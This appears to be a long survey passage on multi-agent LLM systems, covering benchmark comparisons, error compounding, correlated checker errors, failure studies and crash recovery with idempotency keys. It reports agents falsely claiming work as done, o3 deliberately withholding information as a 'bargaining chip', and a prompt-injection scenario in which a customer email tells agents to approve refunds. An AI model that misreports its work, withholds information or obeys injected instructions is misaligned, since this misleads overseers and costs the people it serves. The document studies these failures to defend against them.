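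Another test is relevant to Cursor's practice of pairing an expensive planner with cheap workers. Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in centralized teams on BrowseComp-Plus, and the teams did slightly better when the subagents had the strong model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leading Sonnet 3.7 subagents scored 37%, and the reverse arrangement scored 42%. The OpenAI and Google models showed the same pattern, with differences of 2 and 5 points. These differences are small for a test of 100 tasks, and web research may depend more on the workers than programming from a detailed plan does.

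### Customer service on a shared budget

Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule on work much like the refund desk's. They used τ²-bench, in which a language model plays a customer who contacts an airline, a shop or a phone company. The agent has to follow the company's written policy, and its score depends mainly on whether the customer's records or phone end up in the right state.

In Yang and Shi's centralized team, a lead agent talked to the customer and kept ledgers like Magentic-One's, a database agent made every change to the records, and a policy advisor answered questions about the rules. In a pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Matching total tokens would mostly have penalised the team for rereading its instructions, so Yang and Shi instead capped output tokens, including hidden reasoning, based on what the single agent had used.

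They ran about 7,950 conversations with six smaller models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-9B. Of the 13 pairs of model and company that passed their basic checks, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 and tied in one. Over the 12 pairs in their main analysis, the team lost by an average of 28 points. In the two cases where the 45% rule predicted a benefit, it lost by 13 and 22 points. Without the cap, the team at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens. The team also didn't measurably reduce wrong changes to the records, which a separate policy advisor should help prevent.

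However, the team's lead agent planned without seeing the tool descriptions, which only the database agent had, and about three quarters of its orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not run the full test with it. Their results are a strong reason for caution about this team and about assuming that the 45% rule applies to customer service, but a team with a better-informed lead agent might do considerably better.

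The choice of model to play the simulated customer also affected the result. In the tied case, where the single agent scored close to 45%, the team gained 10 points when the benchmark's default model played the customer. Yang and Shi couldn't tell whether teams become less useful as models improve, because results varied too much between models and companies.

### A chain that beat a single agent

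A fixed order of stages can do better than a single agent or a lead agent. In *An Empirical Comparison of Multi-Agent LLM Architectural Patterns*, Agha and Miqdad (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests for 30 pieces of software, three times with each design.

| Design | Success rate | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 81.1% | $0.083 |
| Sequential chain | 92.2% | $0.089 |
| Lead agent with subagents | 54.4% | $0.308 |

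Agha and Miqdad didn't fix the budget in advance, but the chain cost only 7% more than the single agent, so extra spending is unlikely to explain a gain of 11 points. The design with a lead agent cost almost four times as much and did much worse. In the sample of traces they read, information had failed to get past the lead agent in every task that this design failed. They used one model and one benchmark, and didn't tune the prompts for each design.

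Results also varied by task in *Do More Agents Help?* (2026), which compared seven single-agent and multi-agent set-ups on ten benchmarks with GPT-4.1. The study recorded how many tokens each set-up used but didn't keep that number equal across set-ups.

### Building whole programs with 2026 models

The most recent evidence is in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), which used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to build complete programs on two benchmarks. NL2Repo gives the agent only a written description of a Python library. ProgramBench also gives it a working copy of the program to run and imitate, without the source code. Hidden tests measure how much of the program works.

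The experiment used 30 tasks drawn at random from each benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol worked alone in one condition. In the other, it could choose whether to start subagents, up to 20 at once. In both conditions, a run ended when the agent declared the program finished. A repeat of the ProgramBench comparison used GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol.

With subagents, the share of hidden tests passed rose by about 1 to 5 percentage points, but the runs cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. Lyu and colleagues also saved and scored the programs during the runs, so they could compare the two setups at the same cost. In that comparison, the single agent did at least as well as the one with subagents.

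On ProgramBench, most of the gain from subagents came on hard tasks, where single agents often stopped too soon. On one task, rebuilding a database tool called atlas, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with subagents. Lyu and colleagues then told the single agent to try all of the original program's functions before writing any code, and to check each one before finishing. With this instruction, the single agent passed 75%. On the hard tasks generally, the instruction recovered most of the benefit of subagents at a fraction of the cost. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% on atlas without being told to check, and subagents added only 2 points.

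Lyu and colleagues also ran both designs on three hard tasks for up to 20 hours of agent time. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a run with subagents cost about $500 on average. In these long runs, the team eventually overtook the single agent at equal cost, except when the team's code broke. However, the team's instructions differed, telling the lead agent to use subagents aggressively and give each one its own part of the program. Better advice about organising the work may therefore explain part of the gain.

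Part of the single agent's difficulty was its long conversation history. It kept making small changes to the same code with little improvement. Restarting it at intervals with an empty conversation but its existing code sped up early progress on all three tasks. Anchan and Sen's ledger test had left open whether a single agent could benefit from short contexts without a team, and this result suggests that it can get at least some of that benefit.

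The rest of the gap seems to depend on how the agents organise their code. On a task to build a program that shows differences between files, the single agent put nearly everything in one file, and the team did much better. When the single agent divided its code into modules, the gap was small or the single agent did better. Lyu and colleagues observed this on only three tasks and didn't test it directly, for example by telling a single agent to write modules.

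## How errors arise between agents and spread

Even rare errors add up over a long run. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of 20 steps succeeds only 36% of the time. If a check after every step catches and repairs four out of five errors, the success rate rises to 99% per step and 82% for the whole chain.

```
no check:    0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36
with check:  (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8)²⁰ = 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82
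```

This arithmetic is the same for one agent taking 20 steps as for 20 agents taking one step each. But dividing the work changes its inputs, because a handoff can introduce errors and a separate checker can catch earlier ones.

### Repairs, false alarms and independence

The 82% figure assumes that every repair succeeds. If the check still catches four errors in five but only half of the repairs succeed, the chain succeeds 54% of the time.

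It also depends on the check leaving correct work alone. Let p be the success rate per step without the check, c the share of errors that the check repairs and s the share of correct steps that it spoils. With the check, the success rate per step is

```
p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c
```

At p = 0.95, correct steps outnumber errors by 19 to 1, so a checker has far more opportunities to do harm than good. With c = 0.8, the checker's benefit disappears if it spoils just over 4% of correct steps. Suppose a checker at the refund desk raises a false alarm on one correct step in ten, and half of those alarms lead an agent to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The chain then succeeds 31% of the time, less often than it would with no checker.

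The steps may not fail independently either, which can make the 36% too low. Suppose nine refund cases in ten are easy, with a 99% success rate per step, and the tenth is hard, with a 59% rate. The average is still 95%, but about 74% of cases finish without an error, because most of the errors fall in the same few cases. One mistake can also cause others, as when an agent copies the wrong order number and every later step uses it. These later errors make the run worse, but they don't add to the number of failed runs.

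### Checkers that share the worker's mistakes

Dependence between the worker and the checker is more harmful. Let e be the error rate of both models and ρ the correlation between their errors. When the worker is wrong, the chance that the checker is wrong too is

```
e + ρ(1 − e)
```

With no correlation, the formula reduces to e, so a checker that is right 92% of the time would catch 92% of the worker's errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured the correlation in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by having models choose the better of two responses in cases with a trusted answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation was 0.56. With e = 0.08, the formula then gives about 60%, so a second model of this kind would catch only about 40% of the first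 one's errors. In the 20-step chain, catching 40% instead of 92% lowers the success rate from 92% to 54%, even if every repair works.

Those three models come from different companies, so switching suppliers doesn't guarantee an independent opinion. A checker built on the worker's own model may be even less independent. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model, changing only the random seed, and the judges' errors had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied multiple-choice answers from 71 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. *Great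 Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' errors become more similar as capability increases, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

Adding judges helps less than it would if they were independent. Hossain and colleagues had five small models judge under two prompts each, which gave ten judges with an average correlation of 0.206. Together they carried about as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5 independent judges. The correlation between strong and weak models is lower, at about 0.07, but the weak models are wrong more often. A majority vote of the three leading models was right on 93.3% of the pairs, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven.

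These experiments tested judgements between two texts, so the problem may be smaller for checks that use other evidence. A program that compares the delivery date in the order database with the 30-day limit doesn't share a language model's blind spots, and neither does a test that runs the code.

### The Berkeley failure study

The largest set of annotated failures comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues at Berkeley (2025). They collected 1,642 traces from seven open-source frameworks, including MetaGPT, Magentic-One and ChatDev, another simulated software company. The systems they evaluated failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks, but each system attempted different tasks, so these rates don't show which is best.

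Six experts first read about 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and noted every kind of failure they saw. Three annotators then labelled small batches separately, discussed disagreements and revised the definitions. After three rounds and 15 traces, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. OpenAI's o1 model then applied the finished definitions to the full collection. On traces that people had also labelled, it found 77% of the failures they had marked, 83% of its labels matched theirs, and the kappa between the two was 0.77. Most of the 1,642 traces have labels only from the model.

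The result is a list of 14 failure modes in three groups.

| Group | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
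| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking partly or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

The percentages add up to about 100, so they appear to be shares of all recorded failures, not of runs. In one case of withheld information, an agent in charge of a phone app had the required username format but didn't send it to the supervisor agent. The supervisor didn't request it, and the login failed repeatedly until the task failed.

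Many of the systems had checkers, but their checks were often superficial. Some checkers looked only at whether the code compiled or still contained "to do" comments, although their prompts asked for a thorough review. ChatDev's reviewers passed a chess program that compiled but had bugs when it ran, because nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. The four-in-five catch rate assumed in the chain arithmetic is therefore demanding.

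Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair ChatDev, whose product-officer agent sometimes ended a discussion before the chief-executive agent had agreed. The researchers rewrote the role prompts so that only the senior agent could end a conversation, and told the checker to look for unusual cases. The number of working programs rose from 8 to 11 out of 32 (25.0% to 34.4%), a difference that could easily be chance. Sending work back until the technology-officer agent accepted the reviews raised the total to 13. On HumanEval's short problems, the score rose from 89.6% to 90.3% with the first change and 91.5% with the second.

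The study can't show that having several agents caused these failures, because it didn't run a single agent on the same tasks with the same models. The most common failure, repeating steps, also occurred in ReAct and AutoGPT when they ran as a single loop. One agent can also fail to recognize when to stop, or reason correctly and then do something else, although the study classifies the latter as misalignment between agents. Only three of the failure modes require a second agent by definition (disobeying a role, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input), and together they make up about 4% of the recorded failures. Exchanges between agents may well have contributed to some of the other failures.

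Most of the traces also come from older models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and open models of the same period), so the frequencies may be quite different today. And a label doesn't establish why a run failed or which agent was at fault. Some failure modes were nearly as common in ChatDev's successful runs as in its failed ones. For instance, the rate of incorrect checking was 20% in successes and 25% in failures.

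### Two programmers on separate branches

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and the software company SAP, compared pairs of agents with a single agent. Each of its 652 tasks involved adding two new features to an open-source library. The features were compatible but usually affected the same parts of the code. In the paired condition, each agent built one feature in its own copy of the library and could message the other at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent built both features.

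Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the solo rate. Across all five models, the average drop was 30%. In a smaller test on 46 easier tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent also brought another feature to merge, some of that decline would happen even if the agents coordinated perfectly.

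The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. This reduced merge conflicts, but didn't measurably raise the success rate. Agents that sent a plan in their first message had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for the rest. Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents mostly settled where each would edit, but often didn't settle what the code should do. In one case, two agents agreed on line numbers but never discussed the values their functions should use, so their changes merged cleanly but failed the tests. Yan described the same problem with the bird and the background, but here the agents could talk to each other.

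False reports between agents caused some of the other failures. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it as done. Its partner relied on that report and couldn't verify it, because the agents worked on separate copies. The code was missing after the merge. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes another exchange, in which an agent warned that adding its section to the partner's copy would cause a conflict, and the partner replied that it would add the complete section. The researchers read 50 failed runs closely and attributed 42% to agents that had received a partner's plan but acted as if it didn't exist, 32% to broken or uncheckable promises, and 26% to poor communication, such as unanswered questions.

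The comparison is good evidence against giving two equal agents overlapping work and only a message channel to coordinate it. It is weaker evidence about teams where a lead agent divides the work in advance, or where agents can read each other's code. Giving the partner access to the branch, or requiring the message to include the changed lines, would have exposed the missing check.

### When sharing costs nothing

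Programming partners have to solve a hard problem together, but in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) made cooperation as easy as they could. Ten copies of a model played for 20 rounds. Each copy held some of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory showed who held what. Sending a piece cost nothing, and the sender kept its own copy. The researchers instructed every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

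The best policy is to ask for whatever is missing, send whatever another agent asks for, and submit each task once it is complete. A simple program that followed this policy completed 204 tasks on average. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many, and the weaker o3-mini completed 50% as many.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. The table gives results as a percentage of the program's total.

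| Model | Agents do everything | Software sends the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

When software answered the requests, o3 did almost as well as the program, so it could request pieces and finish tasks. When software sent the requests, o3 still did badly, and the researchers conclude that it was withholding information. Its written reasoning supports this, since 39.3% of its private notes mentioned withholding or bargaining. In one, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had no such notes. GPT-4.1 mini did badly because it couldn't reliably complete the tasks even when every request got an answer.

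The explanation fits o3-mini less well. It answered 94.6% of requests on its own, yet its output fell by about two thirds when software sent the requests. The automatic requests may have changed how the agents behaved, in which case the middle column measures more than willingness. Eight models are also too few to establish how cooperation varies with capability.

Two straightforward remedies raised output. Spelling out the three rules doubled GPT-5 mini's output, and a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's, to about half of the program's total. The last column suggests a simpler design for routine facts. If one refund agent needs a delivery date that another has read, software can fetch it from a shared record, so no agent has to decide whether to answer.

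### A maze with half the squares hidden

Agents may also fail because they misunderstand each other. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2026), Davidson, Fourney and colleagues from Microsoft and the Swiss university EPFL tested 32 models on small mazes. Two copies of a model each saw a map with about half the squares hidden, and they had to reach the goal by discussing and agreeing on every move. As a control, one agent received both partial maps. Nearly every model did reliably worse as a pair than alone, though the pair had the same information between them.

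Some pairs failed in the first few messages. In one pair, a Grok 3 agent gave coordinates as row then column, and its partner read them as column then row. The start and goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order, so neither agent noticed. They then disagreed about which squares were walls, and one agent gave up a correct belief about its own map.

It also mattered which agent spoke first. The score measured how much of the distance to the goal a pair covered. When o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second. When o3 spoke first, it usually set out its whole map and a coordinate system. When it spoke second, it tended to copy its partner's vaguer style. In another test, a single opening message from o3 considerably improved the performance of a pair of weak agents, while bringing o3 in after several exchanges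 helped less. For a developer with only one strong model, this favours using it to write the first instructions rather than bringing it in later to fix problems.

Conversation can also correct errors. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Flash misread a path on its own map as a wall. Grok 3 mini pointed out that this contradicted an earlier message, and Gemini corrected itself. But the odds of any disagreement were 40% lower between copies of one model than between different models. Copies may have less to disagree about, or they may miss the same things, as the judges did.

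### Groups that drift

A group can develop a preference that its members don't show when tested alone. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a naming game. Two agents drawn at random from a group each choose one of two words. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and the game continues until the group settles on one word.

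With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", a single agent had no clear preference. Groups settled on "African" more and more reliably as they grew:

| Agents in the group | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Groups could also reverse a preference. A single Llama 3.1 agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

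An agent with memory M chooses a given word with probability q(M). Testing one fresh agent measures q only for an empty memory. A memory of up to five encounters can take 1,365 forms, including the empty one, and the group's result depends on how the model responds to all the memories that come up in play. Suppose agents that have seen both words equally often lean slightly towards one of them. Each time an agent chooses that word, it enters another agent's memory and makes that agent more likely to choose it. A few early chance choices can outweigh this lean in a small group, but in a large group they average out and the lean decides the result.

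Flint and colleagues simulated most of these groups from probabilities they had extracted from the models, after checking that direct runs gave similar results. All the agents in a group used the same model, neither word was right or wrong, and "misalignment" here means only that the group departs from its members' preferences. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a team of programming agents will behave, but the mechanism requires only that agents adjust to each other's past choices. If ten copies of the refund desk's case agent consult earlier decisions, they could all come to treat a faded print as damage, or all come to refuse it, even though a single copy with no history might decide either way. A developer would have to test all ten copies together, with a realistic history, to detect this.

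### False and hostile messages

Agents can pass on false statements as easily as true ones. Suppose a customer whose order arrived 45 days ago writes that the manager has already approved a refund. If the case agent copies "manager approved" into its message, the next agent receives the claim from another agent, with no sign that it came from the customer. Hostile text can also contain instructions for any agent that reads it to approve the refund and repeat the text in its next message. If agents forward free text, one email could influence every agent at the desk, and if they save the text to a shared store, it could affect other customers' cases the next day.

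A single agent is vulnerable to the same email, and it usually has the payment tool as well. Connecting several agents lets the text spread to more places, but a developer can restrict what passes through each connection.

One restriction is on the form of messages. If the case agent can send only an order number, a date and a reason from a fixed list, the message has no field for the customer's instructions. A false reason can still get through, so the receiving component should check whatever it can against the original records. When agents need the customer's own words, the message should label them as the customer's. This helps an agent treat them as claims to check, though a model may still follow instructions inside them.

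Permissions limit the damage when a false message gets through. If the payment service accepts approvals only from the rule check, a message saying "manager approved" can't release money. No agent that reads outside text should be able to change other agents' instructions. A cap on the number and value of refunds per hour limits how much the shop loses, even if a message fools ten agents.

To help catch honest mistakes, agents should provide evidence that the recipient can check. At the refund desk, the reply agent can look up the payment service's confirmation number before writing to the customer. Khatua and colleagues recommend checkable evidence for programming agents too. These agents could paste the exact code they have agreed on into the message and test the merged result before declaring the work safe.

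## How a failed run is stopped, resumed or undone

Some failures get past every check, and the right response depends on the kind of failure. A crash ends a program partway through its work. A tool error leaves the agent running but without the result it needs. Some runs never end, because the agent keeps acting without getting closer to its goal. A wrong action can also appear successful, as when the agent in Jones's example changed the address on account 132 instead of 123.

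| Failure | In a single loop | In a system of many agents |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The whole run stops | One agent stops, while the others carry on or wait for it |
| Tool error | The error message enters the only history | Only the agent that made the call receives the error, unless it tells the others |
| Run that never ends | The trace shows repeated steps, and the cost keeps rising | Agents trigger each other in a cycle or wait for each other, although each one's own trace may look normal |
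| Wrong action that reports success | Later steps build on the mistake | Other agents receive the report of success without the details that would reveal the mistake |

Ordinary software can detect a dead process, an error message or a rising step count. It would detect a wrong action that reports success only if it compared the result with what the customer wanted.

Timeouts are harder to classify because when the harness stops waiting for a reply, the tool may have finished the job, may still be working on it, or may never have received the request.

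### Errors and limits in a single loop

After a tool error, the harness can add the error message to the history and let the model choose what to do next. If the order database rejects "#4417" because it accepts only digits, the model can try "4417", whereas an automatic retry would send "#4417" again and fail. Anthropic found that telling an agent that a tool is failing and letting it adapt "works surprisingly well". Its research system also uses fixed retry rules and regular checkpoints.

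Researchers test recovery by fault injection, causing a failure on purpose and recording what follows. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults between agents are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe to wait for in a live system.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) applied this method to tool calls. In 1,350 tests, faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A 120-billion-parameter model did not keep a larger share of its normal score than a 20-billion-parameter one, but the share did depend on the software around the model. Many of the injected faults were permanent, so the drop is probably larger than occasional outages would cause. *SSCBench* (2026) also warns that two runs with the same fault and the same outcome can differ in whether a later tool call showed the agent what had really happened. A low score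 may therefore mean that the agent ignored the evidence or that it never had any.

A limit on steps or spending ends a run that would otherwise go on indefinitely. Some of Anthropic's early agents searched the web endlessly for sources that didn't exist. Each step of a stuck loop also uses more tokens than the last, because the model rereads the whole history every time. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 110,000 tokens over 10 steps and 10.1 million over 100. But a limit can also stop a run partway through a task. If the refund agent reaches its limit after paying but before emailing, the customer gets her money without an explanation. The harness should therefore give whoever takes over the case a list of completed actions.

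### What a checkpoint restores

After a crash, the harness can load the last checkpoint and continue from there. Anthropic chose this over restarting because restarts are expensive and frustrate users.

Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo anything the agent has done in the world. Suppose the harness saves the refund agent's history just after the agent concludes that the shop owes $40. The agent pays, and the program crashes before the next save. The restored history contains the conclusion but not the payment, so the model is likely to pay again.

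*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Anthropic's Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. The checkpoint was placed just before a transfer. The agent made the transfer twice in all 10 runs that were restored, and in none of the 10 runs without a restore. The bank rejected repeated reference numbers, but this didn't prevent the second transfer because the restored agent made up a new number. The paper also found user reports of related problems in 12 agent frameworks, including resent emails and repeated charges. These reports show that the problem occurs in practice, but not how often.

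*AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's working environment along with its context, and keeps a memory of earlier attempts so that the agent can learn from them. This can recover a file that the agent damaged in its own workspace, but it cannot undo a payment or a sent email.

Even a perfectly restored history can change meaning. If it refers to "the customer's latest order" and the customer has since placed another, the phrase points to the wrong order. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) recommends saving concrete references where possible, such as "order 4417".

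### Partial failure among several agents

When a single agent's loop crashes, nothing else in the system chooses further actions, but when several agents work together, some may keep working after the agent that started them has stopped.

Suppose a lead agent gives a payment subagent 30 seconds, hears nothing, and tells the customer that the refund has failed. Five seconds later, the payment goes through. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks, including LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK, using small programs that contained no model. In several, a tool's action could still take effect after the caller had cancelled the run or received a timeout. One framework avoided the problem by refusing to set a timeout on a tool it couldn't cancel. In both the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph, an action that came before a pause ran again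 when the run resumed, while three other frameworks kept the completed work.

A late result can also duplicate the work of a replacement subagent. If the lead agent starts a second payment subagent after 30 seconds, both may pay. The developer can number the attempts and have the payment service reject attempt 1 once attempt 2 has started, but the rejection comes too late if the first payment is already on its way to the bank. Khan's remedy is to pass every action through a program outside the framework, which refuses actions from cancelled runs and blocks repeats. In his tests, it stopped every violation, provided that no tool could bypass it, and added about a millisecond per write. When a late result is only information, such as a research report, the lead agent can ignore it or revise its answer.

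Agents can also block each other without any of them failing. For example, the payment agent might wait for the fraud agent's clearance while the fraud agent waits for the payment agent to confirm the amount, and neither would produce an error. Software can find such a deadlock by recording which agent is waiting for which and looking for a cycle, or it can set a deadline on every wait. This kind of deadlock can't happen when a lead agent's subagents never wait for it or for each other, but it can happen when agents with equal roles send each other questions.

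### A crash after the payment

In a pipeline, a queue usually keeps each message until the recipient acknowledges it. The refund for the cracked mug could then go wrong as follows:

1. The queue delivers "order 4417, approved, pay $40" to the payment service.
2. The payment service instructs the bank, and the bank pays the customer.
3. The payment service crashes before it acknowledges the message.
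4. The queue has no acknowledgement, so it delivers the message again.
5. The restarted payment service pays another $40.

Acknowledging the message before paying would replace one risk with another. If a crash came between the two steps, the queue would already have deleted the message and the customer would get nothing.

The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that the payment service sends with the request. The bank stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the original confirmation, P-881, without moving any money.

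The key has to identify the refund. If the payment service makes a new key for every attempt, the bank treats the retry as a separate refund. If the key is just the order number, the shop can't refund $20 for the crack today and another $20 next week for a missing lid. A key such as "Order 4417, refund 1" avoids both problems.

### How often agents repeat an action

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how agents deal with requests that time out, execute late or arrive twice. In 25,930 runs, nine models worked with simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and similar jobs while the test software caused these failures. A separate record showed what had really happened. Any repeated action counted as a duplicate, even if the agent later reversed it, because "a refunded double charge was still charged".

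When the service had carried out the action but its reply was missing, six leading models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked first. Two weaker models repeated it in 18% of runs. But when the request was still on its way, the leading models repeated the action in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, the action happened twice in 74% of runs.

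Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of late requests. Suppose a payment request times out. It may be lost, or it may still reach the bank later, and until it does, the bank's records look the same either way. An agent that guarantees the customer gets paid when a request is lost must eventually send a second one. If the first request was only delayed and arrives after that, the customer gets paid twice.

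Waiting helps if the longest possible delay is short and known. When every late request took 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour gave the right result in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. Keys gave the right result in 92% of runs, in under a minute.

Li also changed the services so that every action that needed a key could accept one. The table gives the share of runs with a duplicate, averaged over four models.

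| Fault | Keys on a few actions | Keys on every action that needs one |
|---|---|---|
| The service acts, but its reply never arrives | 9% | 4% |
| The service acts, but returns an error | 21% | 6% |
| The service acts 90 seconds late | 61% | 9% |
| The service completes half a batch | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivers the request twice | 74% | 7% |

Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key. In two late-request cases, the agent changed the key for the retry, and each time the action happened twice. It is therefore safer for ordinary code to create the key and attach it to each retry.

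Automatic retries by the surrounding software cut the share of runs with exactly the right actions from 72% to 50%. A tool that was supposed to check before each retry led GPT-6 Sol to refer fewer uncertain cases to a person and raised its rate of duplicates after late requests from 50% to 71%. When services gave agents no way to check, leading models usually asked the simulated operator and made fewer duplicates than when they could check. The simulated operator always knew the truth, but a real one might not.

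In 90% of the runs with duplicates, the agent reported that it had completed the task. An employee who read only the final report would have had no reason to look for a second payment.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) found a clearer benefit from checking before a retry. The check looks at all the details of an action, because an invoice record may exist without its amount, and returns done, not done or unknown. But the agent used for comparison was instructed to retry without checking and to leave out keys. When Li added a similar check to agents without those instructions, it made almost no difference to the leading models and lowered duplicates for a weaker one from 40% to 35%.

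Li found that three commercial harnesses performed almost the same as a minimal one, whereas the surrounding software mattered in the experiment with gpt-oss. The experiments measured different things, though. Li counted duplicates and gave every harness the same extra instructions, while the gpt-oss experiment scored how well agents finished tasks when tools failed, often permanently. Li's services are simulated and the tasks come from only 12 templates, so the percentages may not carry over to a real shop, but the argument about late requests doesn't depend on them.

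### Durable execution

*Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) describes how durable execution engines such as Temporal, DBOS and Restate resume a program after a crash. The engine records each outside call and its result. To recover, it runs the program again from the beginning, but returns the recorded result for any call that had already finished.

| Call | First run | Replay |
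|---|---|---|
| Read order 4417 | The engine records the order details | The engine returns the recorded details |
| Pay $40 | The engine records confirmation P-881 | The engine returns P-881 without paying |
| Email the customer | The program crashes before sending | The program sends the email |

If the crash comes after the bank pays but before the engine records P-881, the replay makes the payment call again. Durable execution therefore also needs idempotency keys.

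Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested how these safeguards work together. He ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, using 96 model responses collected beforehand. His full system recorded each action before and after carrying it out, attached a key to it, and, after a crash, queried the outside service to find out what had happened. It repeated none of 200 actions after crashes and duplicate deliveries, while each of three simpler versions repeated 117.

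With its queries to the outside service switched off, the system still made no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that came after an action and before the system recorded it, the system couldn't determine whether the action had happened. A refund desk in this position wouldn't pay a customer twice, but it wouldn't know whether to tell her that her money was on its way. It could ask the bank, or resend the request with the same key if the bank returns the original result for repeated requests.

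The simpler versions avoided some duplicates because one type of action worked only when the case was in a particular state. A shop can use the same protection by allowing a refund to move from "approved" to "paid" only once, though it still has to keep that status consistent with the bank's records.

With these safeguards, the full system handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. When faults prevented it from saving evidence of an action, it left 75 of 100 cases unresolved because it didn't mark an action as complete without that evidence. Xu tested only one implementation on 24 constructed cases, so both figures could be quite different in another system. His paper also hasn't been peer reviewed.

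### When the model answers differently

Durable execution engines match calls to the record by their sequence. A program that reads an order and then pays must make those calls in the same sequence on replay. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) points out that Temporal's exact replay depends on deterministic workflow code, while a model may answer differently the second time. If the model emailed the customer before paying on replay, the second call would no longer match the record. Making the model always choose its most likely output doesn't fully prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change the result, as Zheng and colleagues note.

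The engine can avoid most of this problem by recording each model output as it does other calls. During a replay, it returns the recorded output instead of asking the model again, so the program takes the same path up to the crash. The replay also repeats the model's mistakes, such as a misread delivery date. To correct a mistake, the developer has to discard the record from that point on and let the model decide again, but this doesn't reverse any payments made since then.

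Old observations may also no longer fit the new decisions. If an agent first asked a customer about a mug's colour but now asks whether it is cracked, the earlier reply doesn't answer the new question. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark that restores agents to the moment after one of their own mistakes, has its simulated user give new replies instead of repeating old ones.

Restoring only one of several agents creates another inconsistency. Suppose the case agent has reported a cracked mug and the rule check has approved the refund. If the harness restores the case agent to an earlier point and it now reports that the mug is the wrong colour, the approval no longer matches the case. The system also has to restore the agents that used the first report, or mark the new report as a correction so that they can reconsider.

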